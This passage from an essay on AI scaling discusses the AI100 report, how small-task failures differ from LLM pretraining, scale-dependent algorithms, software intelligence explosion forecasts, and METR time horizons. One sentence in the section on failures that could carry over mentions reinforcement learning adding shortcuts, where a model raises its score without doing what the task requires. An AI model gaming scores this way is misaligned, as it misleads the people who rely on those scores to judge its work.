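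The same distinction helps interpret the November 2026 report from AI100, a Stanford project that publishes an expert assessment of AI every five years. According to Smith, the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but says it is running into limits on data and compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) lists these limits as a shortage of new high-quality data and the cost of computing for the largest models. The panel expects more progress from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

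This is mainly a claim about supply and cost. The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", which concerns economic returns and could be true even if every scaling law held. It says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did, and it does not predict a slowdown.

### How small tasks differ from large-model training

Failures on small tasks tell us most about large models when they happen under similar conditions. Most of the conditions differ:

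| | Typical small classification task | Pretraining of a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns to learn | few, sometimes a single threshold | an enormous number, most of them rare |
| Passes over the data | often dozens or more | usually one or a few |
| Tuning | often one configuration for every network size | many small trial runs before a large one |
| Usual measure | accuracy | log loss |
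| Label noise | from none to a large share of the labels | high, because most sentences can continue in many ways |

Small tasks differ from text in how much of the loss learning can remove. On the one-feature problem, perfect knowledge lowers the loss of a uniform guess by only 28%, from 0.693 to 0.5 nats. A uniform guess among 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, and more than four fifths of that is avoidable if the entropy of text is around 1.7 or 1.8 nats per token, as estimated. Noise alone can't explain why small tasks behave differently, because the label entropy of the one-feature problem, 0.5 nats, is lower than those estimates for text.

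Whether a network can fit the noise then depends on how many times it is trained on each example. A classifier trained for 100 passes over the same 1,000 labels can memorise all of them, while a language model trained on each sentence once has little chance to.

The choice of measure also affects which failures people notice. Accuracy can hide badly wrong probabilities on small tasks, and average log loss can hide the fact that a language model has stopped improving on a particular task.

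### Which failures could carry over

Fitting noise in the training data matters more as fresh text runs short. Under Lovelace and colleagues' formula, doubling a model's size while repeating the same text doubles the penalty for repetition. Fine-tuning even a very large model on a small dataset recreates the conditions of the small tasks.

Of the failures seen on small tasks, shortcuts seem the most likely to carry over to large models, because using them lowers the loss on the training distribution. More data from the same distribution can't remove a shortcut that the best possible predictor would also use. Varied text breaks many accidental correlations, as Gwern argues, but some combinations of features remain rare in any collection. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to get high scores on tasks, adds another kind of shortcut if the model can raise its score without doing what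 the task was meant to require.

Rare errors could carry over for a similar reason. An error like the one on ties in György and colleagues' number comparison would barely change average log loss, but it would still matter for a program that has to work on every input. Scale may make these errors rarer, but a smooth loss curve does not show that they are gone.

Poor tuning in Kaplan and colleagues' small runs has already affected large models. It probably led the developers of GPT-3 and several later models to make them too large for the amount of training text. This inefficiency was expensive, although the large models still improved.

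Other failures are unlikely to recur in ordinary pretraining. The double-descent peak appears when a model can only just fit its training labels, and a model trained for one pass over its text usually falls far short of fitting them all. Yan and colleagues traced some of their peaks to a final batch of a few leftover examples, which hardly matters in a run with trillions of tokens. The nearest-neighbour rule's extra error depends on copying individual noisy labels, and a network has little opportunity to do that in a single pass over the data.

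### Small experiments can mislead in both directions

Some methods help little or even do harm at small scale, and become useful only with much more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In Davidson's invented figures, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale might discard it.

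The opposite mistake is to adopt a method that wins only on small problems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite Richard Sutton's history of AI research, in which methods relying on human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision did well at first and then lost to general methods with more compute. Gwern similarly argues that complicated training algorithms lose their advantage over simple ones as batches get larger. The crossing learning curves in jet classification show the same risk on a task with only two classes.

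Scale-dependent methods also complicate some forecasts. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems would improve AI algorithms faster and faster without needing much more hardware. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, diminishing returns win.

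Past efficiency gains may overstate r, because companies were increasing their training compute at the same time. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, the gain from the new algorithms might be only 2.5 times, which is the relevant figure if compute stays fixed. Davidson guesses the real bias is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

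### What happened to the forecasts

AI has progressed faster than most people expected. According to Smith, the AI100 panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says few people predicted where AI would be today.

Gwern made a similar complaint in 2020. Many experts had predicted in the mid-2010s that deep learning would soon stall, and few reconsidered when it did not. Gwern had also underestimated scale, thinking that by 100 billion parameters the gains might be too small to justify larger models, but GPT-3 stayed on the trend at 175 billion. One exception was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that computers powerful enough to rival a human brain would become affordable in the 2020s, a forecast Gwern considered on track.

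The evaluation organisation METR tracks progress with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software. The best models' horizon grew from a few seconds in 2019 to about one hour in March 2025.

A model still fails half of the tasks at its time horizon, however long that horizon gets. Fast growth in time horizons is therefore compatible with the rare errors and shortcuts that small experiments reveal. But that growth does count against using those experiments to predict that general progress will soon stop. Skalse argued that people are bad at predicting AI and should therefore be less confident in short timelines. The AI100 panel's account suggests that recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress.

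### Why this progress is not a clean test of scaling

The weak hypothesis relates log loss to training compute. Time horizons and benchmark scores measure other things, and both could rise even if pretraining loss stopped improving. Developers have also changed several things at once, using more reinforcement learning, better algorithms, better-chosen data and more computation at answer time. Smith's summary of the AI100 report describes a shift toward reasoning and computation at answer time as data and compute for scaling become harder to obtain.

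In Davidson's invented example, a company's 2026 model is as good as one trained with the 2025 algorithms and ten times the 2025 compute. The company used only three times as much compute, and new algorithms account for the rest of the gain. Someone who plotted the model's ability against the date could credit the whole gain to scale.

The verdict on the strong hypothesis also depends on what counts as scaling. A commenter on Skalse's post objected that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came from carefully selected training data rather than a larger model. Skalse replied that ChatGPT was still mostly a large transformer with comparatively minor additions. Gwern's essay had already included the idea of combining large models with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, so a supporter could count today's systems as a success for the hypothesis, though a critic could equally say that pretraining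 alone was not enough.

A cleaner test would hold the algorithms, the mixture of data and the computation per answer fixed, increase only the scale, and compare the results with predictions registered beforehand. Companies could separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms by also training their newest algorithms with the previous year's compute. Davidson asks them to publish results of this kind.
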